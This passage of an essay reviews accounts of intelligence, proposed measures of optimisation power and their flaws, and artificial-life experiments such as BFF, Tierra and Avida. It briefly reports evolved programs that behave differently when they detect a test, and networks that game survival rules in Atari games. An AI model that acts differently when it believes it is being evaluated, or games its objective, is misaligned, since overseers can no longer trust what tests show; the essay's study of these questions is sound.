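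None of these cases refutes someone who stipulates that "intelligence" means skill at surviving and replicating. But as an explication, the identity claim conflicts with too many ordinary uses of the word, such as calling a childless mathematician brilliant. The origin claim is consistent with the existence of tardigrades and tapeworms, because it implies only that intelligence was one successful way of surviving among many.

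### Applying the biological accounts to the test cases

Agüera y Arcas counts bacteria and language models as intelligent, and Lee's statements about AI and single-celled life cover the same cases. The other entries extend accounts of intelligence to cases their proponents may not have considered.

| Case | Skill at surviving and replicating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Not intelligent, because its skill serves its designers' goals | Intelligent only within chess, where it can look ahead |
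| Beaver | Intelligent, whether its dam-building is innate or learnt | Intelligent, because it anticipates conditions and alters them |
| Natural selection | Not intelligent, because it produces replicators without being one | Not intelligent, because it predicts nothing, although it produces organisms that do |
| Bacterium | Intelligent, through responses that its genes largely fix | Intelligent to a small degree, because it responds to its surroundings in ways that keep it alive |
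| Virus | Intelligent if replication is enough, but not if self-maintenance is necessary | Barely intelligent, if at all, because it hardly responds to its surroundings |
| Language-model agent | Not intelligent in its own right, because it pursues other people's goals and does not maintain itself | Intelligent, because it predicts well across many subjects and can act on its predictions |

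## Can optimisation power be measured?

Yudkowsky's definition has no unit as convenient as the offspring count a biologist can use to compare how fast two fish reproduce. It is quantitative only through the bit score, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random pick would have done as well. Readers found several faults in this score in 2008, and others found more in 2012 and 2023. Many of the faults have good answers, but most of the answers assume that the observer has already chosen the right baseline distribution, and choosing it is the hardest part.

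### One tidy room, three scores

mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reviewed several ways of scoring optimisation, and the discussion of the post includes the example of a robot that tidies rooms. An observer is almost certain that a room would stay untidy without the robot, and gives tidiness a baseline probability of 1/2,048. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits.

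Now suppose that, without the robot, the room's owner would have tidied it herself half the time. The robot does the same work but scores 1 bit. Counting arrangements instead gives a third answer. If the room contains 20 objects that could each be in any of eight places, there are 8²⁰ (or 2⁶⁰) arrangements and only one is tidy, so the robot scores 60 bits.

| Baseline | Chance of a tidy room without the robot | Score |
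|---|---|---|
| Nobody else enters the room | 1 in 2,048 | 11 bits |
| The owner would have tidied it half the time | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| All arrangements of the objects are equally likely | 1 in 2⁶⁰ | 60 bits |

Counting outcomes is the least reliable method, because the total may have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a program has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, and prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, the program scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores 66, although the task is no harder.

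Using probabilities solves part of this problem. If an observer splits one outcome into ten, the ten share its probability and the score stays the same. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined adding a huge number of physically impossible outcomes to the bottom of the ranking, so that any ordinary event would look like a great success. These outcomes have zero baseline probability, so they don't change the score.

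But the score then depends on the baseline, and another reader thought that finding it was "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a good baseline should make tacos less likely in the desert. But to set those probabilities, an observer must already know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what the score was supposed to measure.

The best reply is to run a controlled experiment. Someone records what happens in the untidy room with the robot, then sets the room up again in the same way and records what happens without it. This also answers the worry that an all-knowing observer would never be surprised, and so would never detect optimisation. The score depends on how the actual outcome differs from what would have happened without the robot, so an observer who becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy should give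 the robot a higher score.

The experimenter still has to choose a baseline. Locking the owner out gives the first, which is used to measure what the robot did, and letting her in gives the second, which is used to measure what difference the robot made. Both are legitimate. Larger systems can't be tested this way, because nobody can repeat the history of life without natural selection, or the twentieth century without physicists. It is also unclear what else would have to change in a world without them.

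### Rare answers and hard problems

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the second, the bits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings encode pleasant songs, so the second task scores less. Yet a few lines of code can do the first task, while composing a song is hard.

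Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern immediately. They search programs instead of strings, and a program that prints the same bit repeatedly turns up early. For a mind that could only try strings at random, with a tester that answered yes or no, the first task would be the harder one.

The two levels give very different numbers. In Python, 16 characters are enough to print ten million zeros. At 8 bits per character, random typing would produce that program about once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. Success therefore counts as almost ten million bits of optimisation for a mind that searches among strings, but at most about 128 bits for one that searches among programs. The second figure also depends on the programming language, much as universal intelligence depends on the reference machine.

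Another reader thought that the yes-or-no tester changed the problem. If the tester gave partial credit, for example by counting how many neighbours match, even a simple search could correct the string one bit at a time, but reaching a good song through small improvements would still be difficult. A search's difficulty depends on how all the better and worse outcomes are arranged, whereas the bit score depends only on the size of the region at the top.

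*How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a forum question by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, compares two tasks. One is to find the number that must be added to a given number to reach a given total. The other is to find the true-or-false values that make a complicated logical formula come out as required. Each could have only one right answer among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, so each would be worth 1,000 bits. The first task only requires subtraction, but nobody knows a method for the second that is fast on every formula.

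These tasks differ in how long a program takes to do them. Moving up to the level of programs doesn't separate them, because a program that tries every combination in turn is also very short. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky accepted that some spaces are easier to search than others, but denied any absolute measure of easiness apart from how long random guessing would take. For example, natural selection descends a smooth slope in many small steps, but a human engineer may do it in one leap.

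One reader suggested comparing optimisers over a class of landscapes. On a single hill, a program that always walks uphill does as well as a program that can find the highest of many peaks. But on a mountain range it often gets stuck on a low peak, so its average score is lower. A program that only prints zeros would also do badly on average. This is a good repair, and it fits the requirement that intelligence be cross-domain. However, somebody has to choose the class of landscapes and decide how much each one counts.

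### Exhaustive search and time

One participant in the 2012 discussion dismissed the measure for awarding "a brain-dead algorithm full marks", since unlimited exhaustive search always gets the highest score. The reply was that the score applies to an outcome the system achieves, so it already accounts for the resources the system uses. An AI that someone will smash in a year scores zero if it spends that year on a search that never finishes.

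The reply works because blind search improves slowly. A machine that tests a million random candidates a second and keeps the best will typically reach about 29 bits after ten minutes and about 48 after ten years. Reaching 100 bits would take around 40 million billion years. Exhaustive search achieves the maximum score only on small problems or with practically unlimited time.

The participant largely withdrew the objection, but pointed out that the same algorithm now has one score when given ten minutes and another when given ten years. The measure is well defined only for a whole system, including its code, hardware, power supply and deadline, and not for an algorithm on its own.

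This is acceptable if the aim is to predict who will get what they want, but it makes the score a poor measure of intelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a brilliant AI on an isolated computer, which would score zero because it could not steer anything. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve far more than Einstein. Yudkowsky's full definition requires efficiency for this reason, although Hanson's objection showed that efficiency is hard to express as a ratio.

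A smaller problem is that the score grows with repetition. Suppose a puzzle has eight equally likely positions, one of which is the solution. A machine that always solves such puzzles scores 3 bits on the first and a total of 6 after the second, but it has not become more powerful. Averaging over runs fixes this if there are enough of them. With only a few runs, even a machine that finds the best position 9,999 times out of 10,000 could have an unlucky streak. The commenter who raised this therefore distinguished the optimisation a system exerts on one occasion from its power, which is its expected score.

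### When a high score is evidence

One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a 10-bit result can be evidence against the presence of an optimiser. Whether it is depends on what observers expect an optimiser to achieve. Suppose that outcomes are finely graded. Without an optimiser, the chance of a score between 10 and 11 bits is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048, or 1/2,048. If any optimiser would have reached at least 100 bits, the chance of that score with an optimiser is zero, so the result rules one out. If an optimiser is instead equally likely to finish in any one-bit band from 0 to 100, the chance is 1/100, and the same result favours an optimiser by about 20 to 1.

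The reader who raised the objection noticed this reply, and asked only that anyone who relies on the assumption say so. Under this assumption, a score between 50 and 51 bits favours an optimiser by more than 20 trillion to one. The objection is therefore strongest when scores are modest, or when observers have good reason to expect an optimiser to do much better or much worse than the result they see.

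A participant in the 2023 discussion defended the score by separating measurement from definition. We can measure an object's length without defining an object as something that has length. Similarly, we can define optimisation as movement up a preference ordering and use the number of bits to measure how far up it goes. On this view, a score alone cannot reveal whether there is an optimiser.

### Goals fitted after the fact

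In the 2012 discussion, somebody proposed testing a system against every possible goal and keeping the goal on which it scores highest. The same person immediately saw the flaw that, by this test, everybody would want the laws of physics to hold and would be succeeding perfectly. A reader of Yudkowsky's post similarly asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent. Under this principle, moving bodies follow paths that minimise a quantity called the action (strictly, paths along which small changes make no difference to it), and no human could pick such paths so reliably.

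A sensible baseline gives neither case a high score. The laws of physics would hold whether or not the system existed, so their baseline probability is 1 and upholding them scores zero. Planets would also follow their usual orbits under this baseline. They would score highly only if the baseline treated every conceivable path as equally likely.

Other invented goals are harder to exclude. A car that turns left, then right, then left again perfectly achieves the goal of making those three turns. Yudkowsky's message-length test rules out this goal, as it did the random coin flips. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead considers only goals about things other than the system's own actions, such as where the car ends up. Its measure is also zero for anything the system cannot influence, which again excludes the laws of physics.

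This measure concerns how far a goal explains a system's behaviour, not how much the system achieves. A weak chess player may be as devoted to winning as a strong one. The method also requires an observer to separate the system's actions from their effects. This is easy for a robot, but a growing tree has no obvious boundary between the two.

### Robust convergence

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. Physicists and mathematicians call such target sets attractors.

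Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². With a guess of 1 and Flint's step size, the next estimate is 1.004, and later estimates rise towards 1.41421. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates fall to the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

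Not every first guess works in Flint's program, although he writes that it can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, and a guess of 100 sends the estimates towards infinity. This fits his broader point that every basin has an edge. Builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight, but they won't finish the house if someone destroys all the materials.

Billiard balls also come to rest, but if someone moves one while they are rolling, they stop somewhere else, so they are not an optimising system, however improbable their final arrangement. A bottle cap, an example from the researcher Daniel Filan, confines water molecules to a tiny part of the space they could occupy, so it may count as a considerable optimiser under the bit score. Flint's definition excludes it because a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return. For the same reason, the definition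 does not count winning the lottery as optimisation.

The definition applies to a whole system, so it doesn't require imagining the world without the optimiser. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers if it loses a branch, yet it has no separate part that optimises the rest. Flint calls the degree of this separation duality. He also considers how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand (robustness) and whether a tiny change could give it a different target (retargetability). Changing a few memory cells can send a robot to another destination, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

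Under Flint's definition, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimising system, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over any barrier makes the system more robust. The concept is therefore much broader than intelligence. Requiring the system to learn could bring it closer, as could requiring the system to reach its target in many environments that it could not identify beforehand, which is again the cross-domain condition. The definition also has trouble with a program that finds the minimum of a function by algebra in a single step. The program seems to be optimising, but it has no intermediate estimate to disturb.

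*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* objects to calling the target set "smaller" than the basin. If a program starts from any positive number and ends somewhere close to √2, the sets of possible starting and final numbers are both infinite, and they are the same size in the sense that their members can be matched one to one. One could instead compare the sets by length or probability, but this requires a measure over configurations. The negative logarithm of the target's share of the basin is then a score in bits, with the basin as its baseline. Flint's definition improves the test for whether optimisation is happening, but measuring how much still requires choosing what to compare the target with.

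### Counting how much better an outcome is

The bit score uses only a ranking, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. mattmacdermott thought that the second best of three outcomes should score higher if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Measuring that difference requires utilities, and a score that uses them must not depend on their unit or zero point.

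The post's own attempt measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome. It takes the negative logarithm of the share of expected default utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This formula fails on the example that motivated it, because the second best of three outcomes always scores zero. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the best two contribute all of it.

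mattmacdermott rejected the formula for another reason, its sensitivity to imaginary disasters. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The best one provides two-thirds of the expected utility and scores 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening should change nothing, but it raises the score to 1.58. (The post claims that such an outcome can push the score as low as one likes. In fact it pushes the score up towards the one that the ranking alone would give.)

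The researcher John Wentworth proposes converting utilities into probabilities, which makes maximising expected utility equivalent to shortening a description. This gives a measure in bits, but each extra bit is an extra unit of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the difference in bits between any two plans.

### The impossibility result

A sequel in August 2023 stated the requirements formally. It compares a default distribution of outcomes with the distribution that an action brings about, and scores the change by a utility function. The score should meet six conditions:

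- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying every utility by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
- The score is zero if expected utility stays the same.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

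A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. It should reveal something that utilities alone don't, as Shannon's measure of information reveals something that probabilities alone don't.

The first six conditions can all be met only if the score is an expected utility. The last condition gives each outcome a score and makes the score of any gamble the average of its outcomes' scores. The fifth ensures that ranking gambles by average score gives the same order as ranking them by average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if the averages of two functions rank all gambles in the same order, the functions can differ only in their zero point and unit. The scores are therefore the original utilities on another scale, and the fourth condition puts zero at the default.

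For example, suppose expected utility rises from 40 to 70 and two reference outcomes have utilities of 0 and 100. Dividing the rise by the distance between the reference outcomes gives a score of 0.3. This score meets all six conditions, but it is no more informative than a temperature converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The result makes an interesting measure unlikely but does not prove that one is impossible, because the unit could depend on the default distribution and the utilities in some subtle way.

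Yudkowsky's score meets the two conditions about rescaling and the one about averages, but fails the other three. For example, suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A plan that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A plan with an even chance of the best or worst outcome has an expected utility of 2, but scores 0.79 bits on average. Leaving everything to chance scores 0.72 bits on average, so a low positive score is not unusual.

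Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the condition about averages. His score is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would produce a result at least as good. An action that disturbs the distribution a lot for a small gain scores low, because most of the disturbance was unnecessary. If disturbance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits. Raising it to 99 per cent scores 2.33 bits, and making it certain gives an infinite score. With an extra term for changes that make things worse, this score meets the other five formal conditions. However, it applies only to distributions, so it no longer describes how much optimisation a single outcome represents.

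The conditions are open to dispute. One reader compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, it has to score higher, although the robbery may be far harder. Under the fourth and fifth conditions, optimisation means benefit to the agent, while Yudkowsky meant his ranking to measure how hard a result would be to get by chance. Alex Altair, who has also worked on these measures, argues that utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. On his view, optimisation only means moving up an ordering, so ignoring utilities is not a defect in a measure based on rankings.

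However, a ranking of states is not enough to average a system's performance over time, because an average requires numbers. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers numbering the states from worst to best, starting at 0, but finds this arbitrary. Without numbers, one can only pick out the system's worst, best or middle state, and the choice among these is also arbitrary.

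### Doing without a universal number

More recent work mostly treats optimisation power as a variable in theorems, without measuring it in any real system. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser by how it changes the probabilities of states of the world. An optimiser with zero power leaves these probabilities unchanged. As its power grows without limit, the probabilities concentrate on the states it values most. Any process with these properties counts as an optimiser, whatever units its power is expressed in.

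*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar parameter for optimisation pressure, which controls how far an agent's behaviour may depart from a uniform baseline. The agent pursues an imperfect substitute for what people want. The paper argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the substitute contains an astronomical amount of information about people's real preferences. If the pressure is low enough, some substitute lets the agent do better than people already do. This conclusion depends only on the order of pressure levels, so it would still hold on any scale that kept that order.

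Other researchers still want a numerical measure. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures a person's power in bits by combining their ability to reach many different goals. The formula includes a parameter that rewards reliability, which the designers set according to how much they prefer to avoid uncertainty. Changing this parameter could change the measured power of the same person in the same situation.

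*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses an example with ten possible outcomes to show why no such choice will suit every purpose. In the first situation, an agent can eliminate one outcome, and chance picks equally among the other nine. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that fears a single outcome prefers the first situation, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which situation gives more power therefore depends on what the agent is likely to want.

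Bits of optimisation, like chess ratings, are useful for comparing performance under similar conditions. Chess ratings predict results well because the players play the same game by the same rules and under similar time limits. No rating combines chess and gardening, though people can still recognise a good gardener. If two room-tidying robots face the same rooms, with the same baseline and the same amount of time, the difference between their average scores in bits is meaningful. A claim that a robot has 11 bits of optimisation power is not meaningful without these details.

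Yudkowsky's concept can therefore be useful without a universal number. An observer can expect a strong chess program to win, or a team of builders to replace a missing wall, without calculating any bits. But the observer does need some way of telling what would have happened without the system's actions, in order to distinguish a system that steered the outcome from one that was merely present.

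## Does selection among self-replicating programs produce intelligence?

Researchers can repeatedly evolve populations of self-copying programs to see whether intelligence emerges, which they cannot do with the history of life. These experiments come closest to a direct test of the origin claim, that intelligence arose in replicators under stress. But a population may become better at copying, or come to contain longer and more intricate programs, without becoming any better at solving problems. And if a program does solve a problem, it may be because an experimenter rewarded its ancestors for coming close to a solution.

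### From random code to copying

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether self-replicating programs would appear if nobody wrote one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes in a simple language called BFF. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and the rest do nothing, so a random program contains 2.5 instructions on average. The instructions can move two pointers along the string, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code.

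In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair of strings end to end, runs the result as one program and cuts it in half again. Code and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. There are no rewards or goals.

At first, stray instructions copy a byte here and there. Occasionally this accidental copying puts a copy instruction inside a loop, next to instructions that move the heads. In one replicator from these runs, each pass through the loop moves the write head one place left, copies a byte, and moves the read head one place right. The program writes itself backwards into its partner, starting from the far end. The copy works because the program happens to be a palindrome. When the computer splits the pair, there are two replicators, and each can overwrite a new partner in the next epoch.

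Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They were seldom there from the start, since only three of another 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 epochs. A new replicator is easy to lose, because half the time it is second in a pair, where its partner's code may destroy it. When the researchers planted a working replicator in a fresh soup, it led to a takeover within 128 epochs only 22 per cent of the time. Switching off random mutation made little difference to the long runs, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

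They got similar results with the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, but not with SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest replicator they could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. Even a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none in billions of executions. Whether replicators emerge therefore depends on how easily a language lets a short piece of code copy itself.

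Two members of the same team have since revised part of this account. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that finds a replicator when it first appears, without waiting for it to take over. The soup went through an average of 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared, compared with 29 million when programs were drawn completely at random. Random sampling needed only 450,000 programs when about half the bytes were instructions, and a further adjustment that helped to line up the heads reduced this to 94,000, about 53 times fewer than the soup needed. (The paper gives a factor of 25, apparently because it compares programs with interactions, each of which tests two programs.) Interaction between programs therefore finds replicators faster than completely random sampling, but more slowly than random sampling adjusted by someone who knows the language.

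Complexity Digest's *Computing, Life, and Intelligence*, an abstract of a lecture by Agüera y Arcas, presents the soup experiments as evidence that digital life evolves through mergers (symbiogenesis) and not through random mutation and selection. Knierim and colleagues, who include Agüera y Arcas, tested the role of mergers by cancelling interactions that combined previously copied pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, usually with only a modest delay, but they no longer took over. Mergers in BFF therefore seem to matter more for the spread of replicators than for their origin. The team still believes that living things make powerful use of recombination, but no longer regards BFF as a good model of it.

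The programs in the soup solve no problem except copying. *Computational Evolution*, a blog post whose author independently repeated the experiment, offers a good explanation. The program that runs first can overwrite its partner, so it gains nothing from predicting what the partner would have done. The author changed the rules so that every program ran first once and second once in each epoch. Replicators still appeared, but prediction still gave them no advantage. If brains evolved because prediction helps organisms survive, as Agüera y Arcas thinks, the experiment lacks the condition that led to them. The post suggests a contest in which a program could copy itself only if it first predicted its opponent's behaviour, but its author does not know how to build one.

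### Selection for shorter replicators

Once replicators exist, selection can make them simpler. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Donald Mills, Roy Peterson and Sol Spiegelman published in 1967, using the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. They put the RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of chemical building blocks. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they did this 74 times, gradually shortening the interval to five minutes. RNA that copied itself quickly was more likely to be in the next sample.

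In nature, the virus's RNA has to carry the instructions for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube these instructions were unnecessary, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and there were no bacteria to infect. Shorter molecules also took less time to copy. By the last transfer the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, and it had stopped being infectious long before that. Replication, variation and competition under severe time pressure had caused the molecules to lose abilities.

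Programs can shrink in the same way. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote an ancestor of 80 instructions and placed one copy in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Once its descendants fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. Random changes to the code provide variation. According to *Messenger*, a University of Delaware publication, the smallest program to evolve had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. The largest had over 23,000, but the larger types tended to die out quickly.

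Whether selection favours short programs depends partly on how many instructions each program may execute per turn, which Ray controlled. If every program gets the same number, a short one finishes copying itself sooner. If the number is proportional to the program's length, this advantage disappears, and if it grows faster than length, long programs do better.

Tierra also produced some complexity that Ray had not designed. In one case, a single changed bit turned the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The altered program measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine, but Tierra allows programs to execute one another's code, so they could live as parasites by using a neighbour's. Hosts of 79 instructions later evolved resistance to these parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions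 evolved that could overcome it. Ray also found hyper-parasites, whose copying routine never returns control to a parasite that runs it, so the parasite's processor keeps making copies of the hyper-parasite.

This looks much like an ecosystem, and it supports the view that competition between replicators creates new problems for them to solve. But the programs solved these problems only over generations, through changes in their code, and every solution was a way of copying or of preventing another program from copying. Tierra's operating system also handles much of the replication process, since it sets aside memory for offspring and starts them running. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with von Neumann's, in which the underlying rules are simple and the replicator contains its own constructor. To produce more useful abilities, Ray (1995) suggested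 inserting pieces of application code into the programs and letting them evolve, but a person would then be supplying the starting point.

### Rewards for harder tasks

Avida, a later system, adds tasks to this kind of competition. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) began each run with 3,600 copies of a handwritten program. It had 50 instructions, 15 that were needed for efficient copying and 35 that did nothing. Programs received processor time and could gain more by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings.

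The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs 1 wherever they agree. Given 1100 and 1010, for example, it outputs 1001. The only logic operation in Avida's language is "not and", and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest solution the researchers could write had 19 instructions, none of them for copying.

The easiest functions doubled a program's energy and EQU multiplied it by 32. These rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received over 33 million times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations under these conditions. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations produced more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

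The simpler functions were useful because later ones reused their code. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of these also served simpler functions. EQU could evolve by more than one route, since it still appeared in 124 of 360 populations when the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. A step towards EQU could even reduce fitness. In the closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU stopped working when the researchers reversed that mutation.

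Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that the complex feature's failure to evolve without them confirms the theory. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that selection can build complex features. But the failure also means that copying, mutation and competition were not enough, even with a large reward for the final feature. Avida's experimenters chose which intermediate steps to reward, while in nature the steps depend on what happens to be useful to an organism at the time. Explaining general reasoning in this way requires showing that a similar series of steps led to it.

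In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to a soup in which nobody had written a replicator. They began with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial to calculate, which is awkward on a Z80 because it has no multiplication instruction. A program that gave correct answers for three sample inputs had up to a 100 per cent chance of running with a partner in that epoch, against 30 per cent for a program that failed. Programs that answered correctly still had to copy themselves.

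Copying and calculation evolved together. The earliest successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying code, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. More compact replicators, which left room for arithmetic, later replaced them. This would have happened eventually without any tasks, because mutations damaged the compact replicators less often, but the tasks made it happen much sooner.

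Programs also needed contact with other niches to solve anything beyond linear functions. When 5 per cent of pairings drew on the whole population, programs that could solve an easy problem reached niches with harder ones, and some of their descendants solved those too. Giving a single task to a population 32 times larger than a niche worked much worse, and partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. For quadratic and cubic functions, a sequence of tasks based on the ancestry of earlier successful programs worked better than one that went from easy to hard.

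For comparison, Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the system copied programs automatically. Programs in this version solved more of the harder tasks, because they could use all their space for calculation and the system always copied their code accurately. Programs that copied themselves reached their solutions by more varied routes, but this did not make them better at the tasks. Selection among copies was important for solving the tasks, but the programs did not need to do the copying themselves. However, all the tasks were polynomials, so even the best programs mastered only one narrow kind of problem.

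### Survival in place of a score

In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel Schmidgall and Joseph Hays tried to do without set tasks by turning video games and robot simulations into environments where organisms live or die. Each organism is a small neural network with 32 hidden neurons. At every time step, it has some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in another cell of a row if that cell is empty. Networks that live longer therefore tend to leave more copies, even though nobody ranks or scores them.

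In the simplest environment, a network pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and dies if the pole tips too far. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. After about 300, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled every cell.

The networks playing Atari games often survived by keeping the game from ending. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, where a network died if it conceded a point, one found a position from which the computer opponent returned the ball to the same spot forever. Networks in *Space Invaders* shot every alien except the last and then dodged its fire, because clearing the screen would have ended the game. These are clever ways to survive, but the *Pong* strategy would not satisfy someone who wanted a network that plays to win.

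Schmidgall and Hays got more useful behaviour by adding hunger. A *Pong* network that had to keep scoring points to stay alive found a position where it scored and could not lose. A robot arm that gained energy by touching a target at first spun wildly through every place the target might be. Once movement used up energy, it evolved slow and precise reaching. In *BattleZone*, a tank game, the evolved network's median score of 102,000 was comparable to many of the best on record, though several other methods had done better.

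These results are good evidence that selection for survival can produce skill, but weaker evidence that it can do so without a task, because the rules for death and energy specify one. A simulated cheetah that gains energy only by running forward is in effect rewarded for running forward. Schmidgall and Hays also programmed the copying themselves and evolved a separate population for each environment. They don't report testing whether a network that had mastered one environment could cope with another.

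### Extinctions and energy costs

All these experiments involved stress, but few varied it separately. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) did so in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*. They suspected that repeated mass extinctions favour evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce offspring with new traits. If a disaster spares five of 1,000 niches at random, a lineage that occupies 100 niches has about a 41 per cent chance of surviving, while one that occupies 10 has about a 5 per cent chance. Lineages that diversify quickly are therefore more likely to survive, and afterwards they have many empty niches to fill.

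In their first model, each organism had only a position on a grid of niches and a heritable probability that its offspring would move to a neighbouring niche. Without extinctions, the average probability stopped rising once organisms had filled the grid. With extinctions every 1,000 to 4,000 generations, it kept rising, and it rose most when extinctions were most frequent.

In the second model, neural networks controlled either a wheeled robot in a maze or a two-legged robot. A robot's niche was the square where it finished. To measure a network's evolvability, the researchers made 200 mutants of it and counted how many different squares the mutants reached. Extinctions raised this number in both tasks. They also improved performance, most reliably when they came every 600 generations. The best walker from the runs with extinctions went almost twice as far as the best from the runs without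 them.

Lehman and Miikkulainen acknowledge that they exaggerated the severity of extinctions, though milder extinctions had a smaller effect in the same direction. Evolvability is also a property of a lineage, and an organism can have very varied offspring without being intelligent. The tasks also suited the mechanism, because robots that travel to many different places fill more niches, and both the maze and the walking test require travelling. A disaster that left empty niches but no use for movement would probably not improve walking.

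*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* makes a theoretical argument that is easy to confuse with this one. It extends a model by the physicist Brandon Carter, in which life must complete several unlikely steps before its planet becomes uninhabitable. If a catastrophe can undo the early steps, life must complete them quickly to reach a state that can survive a catastrophe, so these steps come faster in the histories where life succeeds. But the risk also makes success rarer, so the model gives no reason to expect intelligence more often on dangerous planets.

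Scarcity had a limited effect in the polynomial experiment. Cicala and colleagues penalised programs for each step they took to reach a correct answer. Programs evolved to stop as soon as they had finished. A few used an input value to tell whether they were being tested or had a chance to copy themselves, and stopped early only during tests, which is a simple form of sensing and responding. A larger penalty led to solutions that took fewer steps, but it did not change how often solutions evolved.

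Living populations can also differ widely under the same stress. Since 1988, Lenski has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks, with a daily ration of sugar that runs out before the next day. On the website of this long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), he writes that he made the environment as simple as possible and expected little novelty, but that he was wrong. After all twelve populations had gone hungry each day for more than 31,000 generations, one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start.

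### What else intelligence requires

| Experiment | Source of the copying | Source of the task | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qβ RNA | An enzyme that the experimenters added | None beyond fast copying | Faster replication with less complexity |
| Tierra | A handwritten ancestor | None beyond copying | Shorter programs, and complex relations between parasites and hosts |
| Avida | A handwritten ancestor | Rewards for nine logic functions | Complex programs that solve logic problems |
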